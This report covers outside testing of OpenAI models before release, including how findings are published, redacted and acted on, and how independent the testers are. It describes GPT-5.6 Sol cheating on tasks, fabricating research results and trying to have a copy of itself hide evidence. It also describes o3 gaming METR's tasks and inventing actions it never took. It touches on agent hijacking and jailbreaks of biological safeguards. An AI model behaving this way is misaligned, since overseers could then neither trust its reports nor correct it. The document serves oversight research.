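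Deep access could not solve this problem. A chain of thought may help a tester establish that a model cheated, but not whether it would have succeeded without cheating. To find out, METR would have had to fix the weaknesses in the tasks and rerun them, perhaps with different instructions. METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the test itself may have caused part of the high rate.

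METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research tasks and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this mainly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is plausible, but the independent measurement meant to test it failed, and some of the remaining evidence came from OpenAI.

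OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, claims that the model did not reach even the High threshold for self-improvement, which is below Critical. METR's published conclusion covers only the Critical threshold, so it gives OpenAI's claim limited support.

OpenAI had told METR about internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. This partly reassured METR, which thought that since OpenAI had caught and reported such obvious misconduct, it would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But catching a model that hides its behaviour clumsily is only modest evidence that a company could catch one that does it well.

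### Security flaws in ChatGPT Agent

CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker could combine these conventional software vulnerabilities with agent hijacking, in which someone other than the user puts instructions in text that an AI agent reads. CAISI reported the flaws immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day. *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), published by NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, confirms the collaboration but gives no technical details.

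This is the fastest known repair among these cases, but the flaws may not have been found before release. OpenAI attributes the discovery to "ongoing probing" and gives no date, but CAISI probably found them when it attacked the released product. If so, early access would have given the CAISI team a head start by helping it understand how the system was built.

The speed is also partly due to the type of fault. Engineers can often fix a software vulnerability by changing a few lines of code and then check that the attack no longer works. Removing a model's tendency to cheat or invent actions takes longer because it may require more training, which can have side effects.

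### Exploration and fixed tests

Transluce and CAISI made their discoveries mainly through open exploration, which let them investigate a suspicious reply or an unusual piece of software further. METR gave both o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol fixed tasks, but it discovered the cheating by examining how the models had obtained their scores. ASTRAL fell between these approaches because it generated new prompts within a fixed grid of subjects and styles.

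| Case | How the testers found the problem | Was it in OpenAI's system card? | Had OpenAI's own testing missed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTRAL on o3-mini | New prompts on a fixed grid | Not among the external red teaming exercises | Probably not in general; perhaps the failures on recent news |
| Transluce on o3 | Conversation, then automated investigators | Not among the third-party assessments | Unknown |
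| METR on o3 | Fixed tasks, then close reading of runs | Yes | Unknown |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Fixed tasks, then detection of cheating | OpenAI acknowledged cheating | No, at least not the general behaviour |
| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent | Open-ended security testing | Probably found too late for the launch card | Almost certainly |

Exploration is better than a fixed test for finding a problem that nobody has defined yet. A fixed test of o3's factual knowledge could have marked an answer correct without revealing that the model had invented a laptop to explain it. But exploration gives a poor estimate of how often a problem occurs, as Transluce's 71 transcripts show.

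If METR had collected only the scores from its fixed tests, o3 would have looked like an unusually good programmer because it cheated. A team with two weeks of access might learn more by running half as many tasks and examining the strange results.

### Whether OpenAI already knew

OpenAI may already have known about a problem when an outsider reported it. Showing that internal tests had missed the problem would require OpenAI's records from before the report, which the company has not published for any of the five cases.

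The evidence is strongest for ChatGPT Agent. The flaws were probably in a product OpenAI had already launched, and the company fixed them as soon as it heard about them. Its staff are very unlikely to have known about them and left them open. Similarly, UK AISI's work on biological safeguards led OpenAI to fix faults in how its filters were configured.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, however, OpenAI had already seen related misconduct in its own use of the model and told METR about it. OpenAI also acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in the system card, as quoted by R&D World. METR's contribution was to show how badly cheating could damage a particular measurement of ability.

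It is less clear whether METR's earlier finding about o3 was new to OpenAI. OpenAI credited the finding to METR in its system card but did not say there whether its own staff had seen the same behaviour. They knew about reward hacking in general, because OpenAI's researchers had studied how models respond to training that penalises it. METR may still have been the first to find the specific tricks that o3 used on METR's tasks.

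System cards also don't fully record who found what. Two cards omit ASTRAL and Transluce from their lists of outside tests. OpenAI's staff may still have read the results and acted on them, or the results may have arrived after the text was nearly finished. The Spanish team was still testing two days before the o3-mini card came out.

### What published successes leave out

These cases show that outsiders can find real problems in models that a company has already tested. The share of problems that outsiders find cannot be calculated from these cases, because that would require knowing how many problems each model had, including those that nobody noticed.

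The published cases are also a selected group. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many of the researchers it admitted in 2024 tested a model and found nothing. Researchers who find nothing may not write a paper, which makes the programme look more productive than it was. Alarming results may have to stay confidential, which has the opposite effect, and there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

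Even within a single test, the number of missed cases can be hard to estimate. METR compared its two ways of detecting reward hacking on the same runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model that searched transcripts found four real cases, and the check for high scores found three. Only two cases appeared on both lists, so the methods found five in total.

The overlap gives a rough estimate of the total. The score check had found two of the other method's four cases. If it also found half of all the cases, its three finds mean there were about six in total, and the two methods together had missed perhaps one. With such small numbers, the true figure could easily be different. The estimate also assumes that the methods miss different things. A subtle cheat that barely raises the score and looks innocent in the transcript would escape both, which would make the estimate too low.

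A company could apply the same idea to early access by giving two teams the same checkpoint and the same broad question, and keeping their findings separate until the end. If the teams found mostly the same faults, that would suggest, but not prove, that few obvious ones remained, whereas almost no overlap would mean there were probably many more. The company could also plant known faults in a test version and count how many the testers found, or list the problems discovered after release and check whether they were present in the version outsiders received.

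None of this would fully solve the problem of a model that learns to hide its behaviour. METR warned that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because the models might have become better at evading detection. If testers find less cheating in a later model than METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol, they will need other evidence, such as training records, to tell whether the model has improved or only become harder to catch.

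## Reporting the findings and acting on them

A company is unlikely to fix a fault that its own staff cannot reproduce, especially in the week before a launch. The tester's notes therefore need to include the exact prompts, the model version and settings, and how many attempts worked and how many failed.

### From the tester's notes to a repair

The tester also has to show that the fault matters. CAISI at first thought the two flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent were useless to attackers, because other protections in the product blocked them. The team then found a way past those protections, and the combined attack worked about half the time, OpenAI reports. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. If CAISI had reported only the original flaws, OpenAI might reasonably have given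 them a low priority.

A tester with two weeks of access may not have time to build a full demonstration. It seems better to send a short warning at once and follow it with the evidence.

The company then decides what kind of repair the fault needs. After UK AISI's reports on biological safeguards, OpenAI tested its monitoring against a set of universal jailbreaks that the institute had found. Such a test shows whether a repair works against those attacks. A filter can stop the known attacks and still miss a slightly different one, so the institute's new attempts after each repair were at least as important.

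Some findings will not lead to a fix. The company may think the tester is wrong, or accept the risk because a fix would make the model much less useful. Either decision can be reasonable, but the company should tell the tester why. In its methodology review for gpt-oss, for example, OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting some of the assessors' recommendations.

A serious finding also has to reach the people who decide on the release. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, and an outside tester normally can't see how staff have summarised the finding for them. Staff could describe the same result as "the model sometimes takes shortcuts" or "the model tampered with its own scoring". Letting testers write or check that summary would take the company very little effort.

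OpenAI has told the Future of Life Institute that it reports findings from outside testers in its system cards "where possible and relevant". OpenAI judges what is relevant, so a tester who thinks the public needs to know more has to publish separately.

### Who may publish, and when

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. One contract allows the assessor to use its work in research publications if the use is not commercial, the publication discloses no confidential information without OpenAI's written permission, and OpenAI has approved the text in writing.

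OpenAI says it reviews these texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and gives METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's report on o1 as examples that passed the review. But the excerpt does not limit OpenAI's grounds for refusing approval, so an assessor with an unwelcome finding has to trust OpenAI to keep to its stated practice.

The definition of confidential information covers unreleased models and their outputs, including "versions and snapshots" that are still unreleased when the assessor wants to publish. An early checkpoint therefore stays confidential after the finished model is released. If an assessor found that a checkpoint helped with a dangerous task and OpenAI fixed the problem before launch, the assessor would still need permission to disclose the problem publicly, even though the story would reflect well on both of them.

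The terms of the agreement are confidential too. On a strict reading, an assessor needs OpenAI's consent even to tell readers what access it had and for how long.

Another excerpt is less restrictive. It lets a researcher publish non-commercial results from the public version of a model without approval, and it ends most confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. But OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra in 15 months, so a finding published after two years would be mainly of historical interest.

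Outside researchers can publish findings as soon as a model launches. Transluce published its work on actions o3 falsely claimed to have taken on 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI launched the model. People could read about the problem as they began to use o3, and the report revealed nothing about an unannounced product. The publication date doesn't show how long OpenAI had known about the findings or whether it had time to act on them.

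### What OpenAI asked of assessors in September 2026

On 22 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would let outside groups assess its models during training as well as before launch. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the announcement named no partner and set no access terms. A companion document by Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with external safety experts, lists four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work.

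One area is OpenAI's safety cases, which consist of safety claims. OpenAI defines these as specific assertions about a model that evidence can test. According to Constantin, a claim should state which risks it concerns, when it applies, what it assumes and what its limitations are. Assessors would check whether the evidence supports the claims and whether staff kept to the conditions in the safety case. They would also look for training methods that reinforce deception, reward hacking or getting around restrictions.

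A safety case could make outside findings harder to set aside. A company can weigh a worrying observation, such as "o3 sometimes cheats", against other considerations. But if the safety case claims that training did not reward cheating, evidence that it did contradicts a claim on which the company based its decision. The company then has to withdraw the claim, find better evidence or explain why the decision still stands.

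Assessors with grey-box access would also test whether the full set of safeguards around a model withstands jailbreaks and prevents the model from giving attackers substantial help in biology and cybersecurity.

Under the principles, developers would also get time to fix problems before assessors publish, and could request redactions. In *OpenAI新举措*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 杨 says OpenAI's conditions for effective reviews include strong independence, scientific rigour and a clear division of responsibilities.

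A right to request redactions is weaker than OpenAI's right under the 2025 contracts to approve the whole text. But a published principle does not change a signed contract, so an assessor would want the new wording in its own agreement. Apollo Research got something close to this as an embedded assessor. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which do not let OpenAI request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

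Delaying publication to allow repairs makes sense when publishing would help an attacker. If a tester has a jailbreak that works on a product already in use, publishing it before the company can respond puts people in danger. The argument for delay is much weaker for a finding like Transluce's. Knowing that o3 falsely claims to have used a laptop doesn't help an attacker, but it lets users check the model's answers more carefully. A repair period that ran past the launch would keep that warning from users when they needed it.

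A fixed end date for any delay in publication would help, because retraining a model can take months and may not work. Without one, a company could postpone publication for as long as it kept working on the problem.

### Four reasons to change a draft

A company that reviews a tester's draft may ask for changes for four quite different reasons.

| Reason | A fair request | A misuse | What a reader can look for |
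|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct a figure or the name of a checkpoint | Replace the tester's interpretation with the company's | Both interpretations, where the two sides disagree |
| Dangerous detail | Remove a working jailbreak or a step towards a weapon | Call an embarrassing result dangerous | The result and the general type of attack, without the method |
| Trade secrets | Remove details of the model's design or training data | Treat the test conditions as secret | The version, access and time, even if other details are missing |
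| Reputation | None | Soften or delete an unfavourable conclusion | A conclusion much vaguer than the evidence for it |

Readers see only the final text, so they can't tell why a passage was removed. The most practical remedy is to mark each redaction where it occurs, with the reason and the name of whoever asked for it. Readers can then keep some confidence in the report if the company removed the name of a training dataset, but they should be suspicious if it removed the researchers' estimate of how often a behavior occurs.

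Even if each redaction is labeled with a reason, a company could give a false one. A trusted third party could read the full version and check that the redactions are fair. Government institutes could do this for biological and cyber tests, where much of the evidence has to stay secret anyway.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), distinguishes three audiences. The developer may need every detail of a vulnerability to fix it. Trusted bodies, such as governments, can receive sensitive material under controls. The public should get enough to understand and judge the result, but nothing that would help someone repeat an attack. If a set of test questions is too dangerous to publish, ISED suggests describing how the evaluator built and checked it, perhaps with harmless invented examples.

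To limit contamination, ISED also recommends keeping back a large part of any test set.

### What a usable report contains

A reader who wants to rely on a finding needs to know at least six things about the test:

- **Version:** which checkpoint the tester used, and how it differed from the released model.
- **Access:** whether safeguards were on, and whether the tester could read the chain of thought or look inside the model.
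- **Time:** the dates when access began and ended, including any interruptions.
- **Harness:** the tools, prompts and budget the model had.
- **Limits:** what the test did not cover, and how uncertain the results are.
- **Requests:** what the tester asked for, what the company refused, and how the refusal affected the conclusions.

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* calls for much of this, including the system tested, the harness, the elicitation methods and the checks on the results. It does not mention requests that the developer refused, which are easy to leave out because they produce no data. But a finding of no scheming is much weaker evidence if the tester asked for the chain of thought and didn't get it.

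Reports also often omit uncertainty. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a second model that scores 87 may not be any better.

Two research teams have compared published reports with checklists of this kind, and both found large gaps. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary of an evaluation's context. An audit card explains the reasons for the method, its assumptions and its limitations. It also states who the auditors were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work.

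The team scored 20 reports on frontier models from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. The average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluators had tested (1.25), and lowest on access and resources (0.35) and on selection and payment (0.15). No report gave a comprehensive account of access, and 13 of the 20 gave no information about it.

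Outside testers did no better than developers at reporting selection and payment. Every report in the sample from METR, Apollo Research or a government institute scored zero. Confidentiality clauses like OpenAI's may be part of the reason, but some testers may not have thought to include the information.

The scores measure how fully a report describes an evaluation, so a bad test can score well if it is thoroughly described. OpenAI's o3-mini system card scored 0.89, close to the average, but that doesn't show whether its tests were good.

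STREAM is a more detailed checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied it to the developers' own reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. McCaslin had led the work on STREAM, so this was partly a trial of the team's own standard. Before finalising their assessments, the three researchers sent them to the companies and considered any objections.

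At least one of the three reports met 16 of the 23 criteria fully or partly, but only eight fully. Coverage varied a good deal between tests. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, and eight of 22 for a set of long biological questions. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most five of 19.

None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. None included an example question, a full account of the elicitation, or a statement of what result would have changed the company's mind about the model's abilities. The last omission matters most for a release decision, because a company that does not name such a result in advance can explain away almost any score.

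Reed and colleagues also show that a detail as small as the version of a test can change a conclusion. SecureBio, which designed the Virology Capabilities Test, recommends a version in which the model has to find every correct answer. When SecureBio ran that version, OpenAI's o3 scored 44% and its predecessor o1 scored 35%. OpenAI reported results from an easier version, in which the model picks one correct answer. Both models scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no better at virology. The easier version had probably stopped distinguishing between good models.

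STREAM also asks how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment, and whether anyone seriously disagreed about what they meant. Outside testers could usefully answer both questions. A report delivered the evening before a launch is very unlikely to have affected the decision, even if it is thorough and correct.

### Whether findings change releases

The best evidence that an outside finding made a difference is a record of the finding, the resulting change, and a new test of the repaired system. Companies often provide much less. In its answers for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says its model review is "informed by results from testing" with third-party assessors. That description could apply whether an assessor's results stopped a dangerous launch or someone at the company only read them.

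OpenAI said in its November 2025 account that it would explain how outside assessments have shaped deployment decisions, but it does not identify anything about a launch that would have been different without them. In its examples, the assessors' comments changed how OpenAI tested gpt-oss, and the judgements of biology experts formed part of the overall assessment for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

UK AISI's work on biological safeguards is much stronger evidence. OpenAI describes the types of fault the institute found and the repairs that followed, and reports that the institute agreed the safeguards had improved substantially. Some of this happened before GPT-5's release, so outsiders had helped change the product customers received. The flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent also led to a documented repair, but probably after launch.

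SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra may be the clearest case of a change to a model itself. With the separate classifiers disabled, the early variant rarely refused to help evade DNA screening, but a later variant that OpenAI supplied before the launch always refused. The order suggests that SecureBio's finding prompted the change, though OpenAI might already have been working on the problem.

All of these are changes to a model or its safeguards. OpenAI does not appear to have published a case in which an outside tester's finding made it delay or cancel a release. It did restrict a release in June 2026 at the US government's request, but such a request can be made for reasons unrelated to any test.

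The lack of an announced delay is weak evidence that none occurred. A company that postpones a launch by a week has little reason to announce it, and early testing should make delays less necessary because it leaves more time for repairs. But outsiders can't distinguish a company that delays quietly or fixes problems early from one that launches on schedule whatever the testers find. It would help if each system card included a short log of every serious outside finding, with the date OpenAI received it, the response and the result of any retest.

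### Advice or a condition of release

OpenAI currently treats outside findings as advice. There is a good case for this, because the company's staff can see all the evidence, while each tester sees only part of it, and testers make mistakes. In the o3-mini study, about a third of the replies that GPT-3.5 had labelled unsafe turned out to be acceptable. METR's main measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, and it is hard to see how a rule could have turned that range into a yes-or-no decision.

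A veto might also make testing worse. If one bad report could cost a company weeks of sales, the company would have a strong incentive to choose lenient testers and give them as little access as possible. Companies may cooperate more openly with testers who can only advise.

The company that weighs the researchers' advice also profits from the launch. A finding is most inconvenient just before release, when the staff are tired and the marketing is ready. Brundage (2026) points out that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts. Investors would not accept accounts that a large listed company published before its auditor finished, even if the company promised to read the auditor's comments carefully.

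The comparison with financial auditing also suggests a rule that would not give assessors a veto. An auditor can publish a critical opinion but does not run the company. Similarly, an AI company could commit not to launch a model until its assessors have delivered their reports and it has answered each serious finding in writing. Under this rule, METR could have delivered its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol with an explanation of why none was reliable, and OpenAI would have had to explain why it was going ahead.

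Such a rule needs a deadline, or a slow tester could delay a product indefinitely. It also needs a definition of "finished", since UK AISI's work on biological safeguards continued through two launches and was not meant to end with either. With both in place, the delay might be small. SecureBio and UK AISI both finished their pre-release tests of GPT-6.2 Astra four days before OpenAI launched it.

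The rule would work less well for researchers admitted through an open call. A company can't reasonably hold a launch for every university project, and some of those projects will never produce a report. It could instead set a deadline for participants to submit anything they consider serious, and promise to respond before release. The team testing o3-mini finished only two days before the launch, so a company would need to set an earlier deadline than that or delay the launch.

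## Who selects, pays and can remove the testers

Even if a company had to answer its assessors in writing before every launch, it could still choose assessors who were unlikely to find much. To judge how independent a tester is, a reader needs to know who chose the tester, who set the question, who paid, and who could end the access or sue. Testers may also soften a report because they hope for a job or another contract.

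### Choosing the tester and the question

OpenAI chooses its outside testers, whether they apply or it invites them. It must also approve each person Transluce sends to work at OpenAI's offices during a six-week pilot starting in early December 2026, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

A company that selects its own testers can leave out its critics, or end up with like-minded testers without meaning to. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) warn in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff and contractors.

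Companies keep control over who tests their models mainly to protect trade secrets and stop dangerous versions of a model from leaking. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI screen staff for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which gives it less control than a free choice of testers would. But outsiders cannot check why OpenAI turned somebody down. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the security checks to an oversight body, which would remove much of the case for letting companies pick their own testers.

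A company can also limit an honest tester by influencing which questions the tester studies. It has some reason to do this, because its staff know what is new in the model and have to support the tester's work. The researchers OpenAI invited in 2024 proposed their own questions, but they needed to use OpenAI's model to answer them.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined twelve African AI evaluation projects. Teams that designed their own tests but relied on others for models, computing power or funding were at most partly independent. This is partly because Adan and colleagues count a team as fully independent only if it can continue testing without anyone's approval. By that standard, no tester with early access is fully independent.

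### Unpaid, paid and publicly funded testers

Unpaid testers have no fee to lose. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Unpaid testers still need money for salaries, which often comes from donors. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as safer than a company's free credits, because the evaluator controls the grant for the funded period, while a company can withdraw its credits.

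But donors may have their own interests. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that evaluation groups have substantial ties to the AI industry through billionaires and their foundations. Unpaid work also excludes people who cannot afford it, such as a toxicologist who would need to take a month off.

Paid contractors can at least ensure that their fee does not depend on the result. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had paid some private consultants but had not tied the payment to their findings. Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally asks for the market rate and refuses any fee that depends on the outcome. It also refuses separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a company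 off that company's evaluation.

These rules cover the current contract, but an assessor may still want to win the next one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. An agency knew that a strict rating might lose it the client, so it had a reason to be generous even without a bonus for each good rating. An AI assessor with few possible clients is in a similar position.

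Publicly funded institutes depend least on the companies for money. But they still need the companies' permission to test unreleased models, and governments have interests of their own, as the US request to withhold models from UK AISI showed in September 2026. An institute is probably the best choice when a bad result would be very expensive for the company, if the institute can get the model.

### Ending access, and hopes of a job

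A company needs to be able to cut off a tester quickly, without waiting for a committee, if an account leaks or an agent starts attacking real websites. But OpenAI's Early Access Terms also let OpenAI cancel access for other reasons, and a tester who fears losing access may avoid embarrassing the company. Adan and colleagues cite research to support the claim that dependence on a company's infrastructure creates this pressure even without censorship.

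An agreement could let the company suspend access at once for security reasons but require it to justify any permanent removal to someone outside the product team. Transluce's terms include part of this. Transluce can take disagreements about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go directly to the committee. The committee is part of OpenAI's governance, but it has less reason than the launch team to care about a release date.

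Hopes of future work are harder to control. Bak-Coleman reports that one evaluator on an assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. He cites METR's own disclosures, so METR appears to have been open about this. He also points to a former OpenAI employee who joined METR and received credit on a report evaluating OpenAI.

Neither case shows that anybody changed a finding. Companies and assessors need the same rare skills, and banning all moves between them would leave both short of staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes cooling-off periods for moves in either direction. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) also suggests rotating evaluators so they don't become too familiar with one company.

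### An experiment on pollution auditors

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows what can happen when companies choose and pay their auditors. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to hire auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for false reports.

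Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly put about half of the plants into a new system for two years, while the others continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
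- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. It was 45,000 rupees in the first year, compared with the 24,000 or so that other plants reported paying.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

The usual price was below the estimated cost of a proper audit, so some auditors had probably never taken all the readings they reported.

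Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported readings within the legal limit, often just below it. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to do this. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

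The experiment made all four changes together, so it cannot show whether random assignment or central payment would have worked alone. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to other sectors. AI testing differs from the setting they studied in at least three important ways.

A second engineer can check a pollution reading by measuring the same pollutant at the same outlet a few days later, but two AI assessors may disagree because they made different, reasonable choices, as METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show. Paying AI testers more for agreeing could penalize the one who found something the others missed.

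The plants also had a legal duty to submit audits, and the regulator could cut off their water and electricity. But an AI company that dislikes its assigned tester can decline a voluntary test, so random assignment might lead to less testing unless a law required testing.

Gujarat's auditors competed on price in a market where many reports were widely considered worthless. There is no comparable evidence of false reporting by METR, Apollo or SecureBio, all of which have published findings unwelcome to developers.

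We therefore can't infer much about AI from the size of the effect. But the experiment makes it hard to believe that certificates and rotation are enough, because Gujarat had both. Repeat checks would be the easiest part to copy. A company could let a second team rerun a random sample of an assessor's tests, with someone else choosing the sample.

### Protection from lawsuits

A company could sue a tester for revealing confidential results or for breaking its terms, such as by jailbreaking a model. Even an unlikely lawsuit can frighten a university researcher without a legal department. Researchers have therefore called for a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against people who test a model in good faith.

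Companies reasonably object to an unconditional promise, because a thief could claim to be doing research. Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who follow established good practice, and they want to avoid a "liability gap" in which nobody is responsible for harm. The July 2026 incidents show why such a gap matters. If a tester's agent breaks into a stranger's website, the developer's promise should not prevent the stranger from suing.

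The EU's Code of Practice contains a detailed version of this protection. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators who test their released models and publish the results. The evaluators must meet certain conditions, such as following the company's procedure for disclosing flaws and not deliberately misusing personal data. The company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

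Signatories must also publish their criteria for selecting these evaluators, which OpenAI did not do for its 2024 programme. But this part of the code covers monitoring after release, so testers with early access would be wise to get the same promise in a contract.

### AEF-1 and the assurance levels

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations in its AEF-1 standard. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need enough technical access, computing power and time, and they must control the scope and methods of their evaluation and how they present the results. At a minimum, they must be able to ask the model open-ended questions. The developer must not control the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest. People who directly own shares in the company, or whose immediate family does, may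 not take part.

METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the first to adopt the standard, according to the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). This open letter also calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues when an evaluator reaches unflattering conclusions.

Bak-Coleman found gaps in AEF-1. Its checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff simultaneously work for the developer or a direct competitor. The answer was accurately "No" for the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic, but a reader who saw only that answer would have missed the conflict. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months. The Forum could easily fix the gaps by adding questions about recent work and any job discussions.

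He also notes that AEF-1 bars control by the developer but does not expressly bar control by a competitor. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. Disclosure may be enough for a small stake, but a competitor that controlled an assessor could gain from a harsh report on the developer and from any secrets it learned.

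*Frontier AI Auditing* addresses a different problem, which is that "independent audit" can describe anything from a week of prompts to a full inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies:

| Level | What it involves | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | A baseline for all frontier AI |
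| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less trust in the company's statements and a wider look at the organisation | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and broader checks than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible; needs research and pilots |
| AAL-4 | Enough checking to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible; needs research and pilots |

A researcher with an ordinary API account would probably not reach even AAL-1. The research could still be good, but the label would stop a company from presenting it as an audit. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations, including METR and Apollo, that could expect to do such audits, so they have an interest in demand for audits growing.

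### Letting somebody else choose and pay

Kalkar and colleagues propose that a fund's administrator, rather than the developer, choose and pay the assessor for each job. Developers would pay a compulsory fee into the fund. A separate body would decide which assessors were qualified. Neither developers nor assessors would help govern the fund. The fund would keep a reserve for repeat tests that neither developers nor the original assessor could block. Assessors could not sell developers advice on fixing the problems they found.

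Drug regulation works similarly. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that fund the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials, but they cannot choose a more lenient reviewer.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) also proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would have companies pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, and the Frontier Model Forum would bring the first members together. The fund could start sooner because it needs no new law, but the Forum belongs to the developers, and a voluntary fund lasts only as long as they keep paying. Kalkar and colleagues see the same weakness in Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta put $130 million into an independent trust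 for the board, but the board still depends on Meta to add more money.

Assigned assessors may also lack the right skills. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, while only a few organisations can properly test a model's knowledge of virology. An administrator would have to choose among specialists, and on some subjects there might be only one.

For open calls, the Health Effects Institute may be a better example than any of these funds. The institute studies air pollution with joint funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry, but independent committees evaluate its projects. OpenAI could pay for a round of early access and let an outside panel choose the researchers, while OpenAI checked only their security. Critics would then have a fair chance of getting in, and OpenAI could still protect the model.

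### What the rules required in December 2026

No US or EU law in force in early December 2026 required a company to let outsiders test every frontier model before release.

| Measure | Status | What it requires or would require |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding law | Developers must evaluate general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary to sign | Signatories use qualified outside evaluators, with exceptions |
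| California SB 53 | Binding law | Large frontier developers disclose how they use outside evaluators |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding law; audits start in 2028 | Large frontier developers undergo an independent audit every year |
| California SB 813 | Binding law, but optional for developers | The state designates qualified verification organisations by 2028 |
| FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced in July 2026 | Federal bill | Very large developers would undergo an assessment every six months |
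| White House Accord | Voluntary commitment | Six companies hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 |

The EU code, which OpenAI has signed, comes closest to a general rule on testing before release. Besides running their own tests, signatories commit to having independent outside evaluators test a model for systemic risks. They may skip this if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and could not find anyone qualified. In the second case, they must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

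The code lets the company choose the evaluator, and a company could define "qualified" so narrowly that few people pass. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code also calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means in practice.

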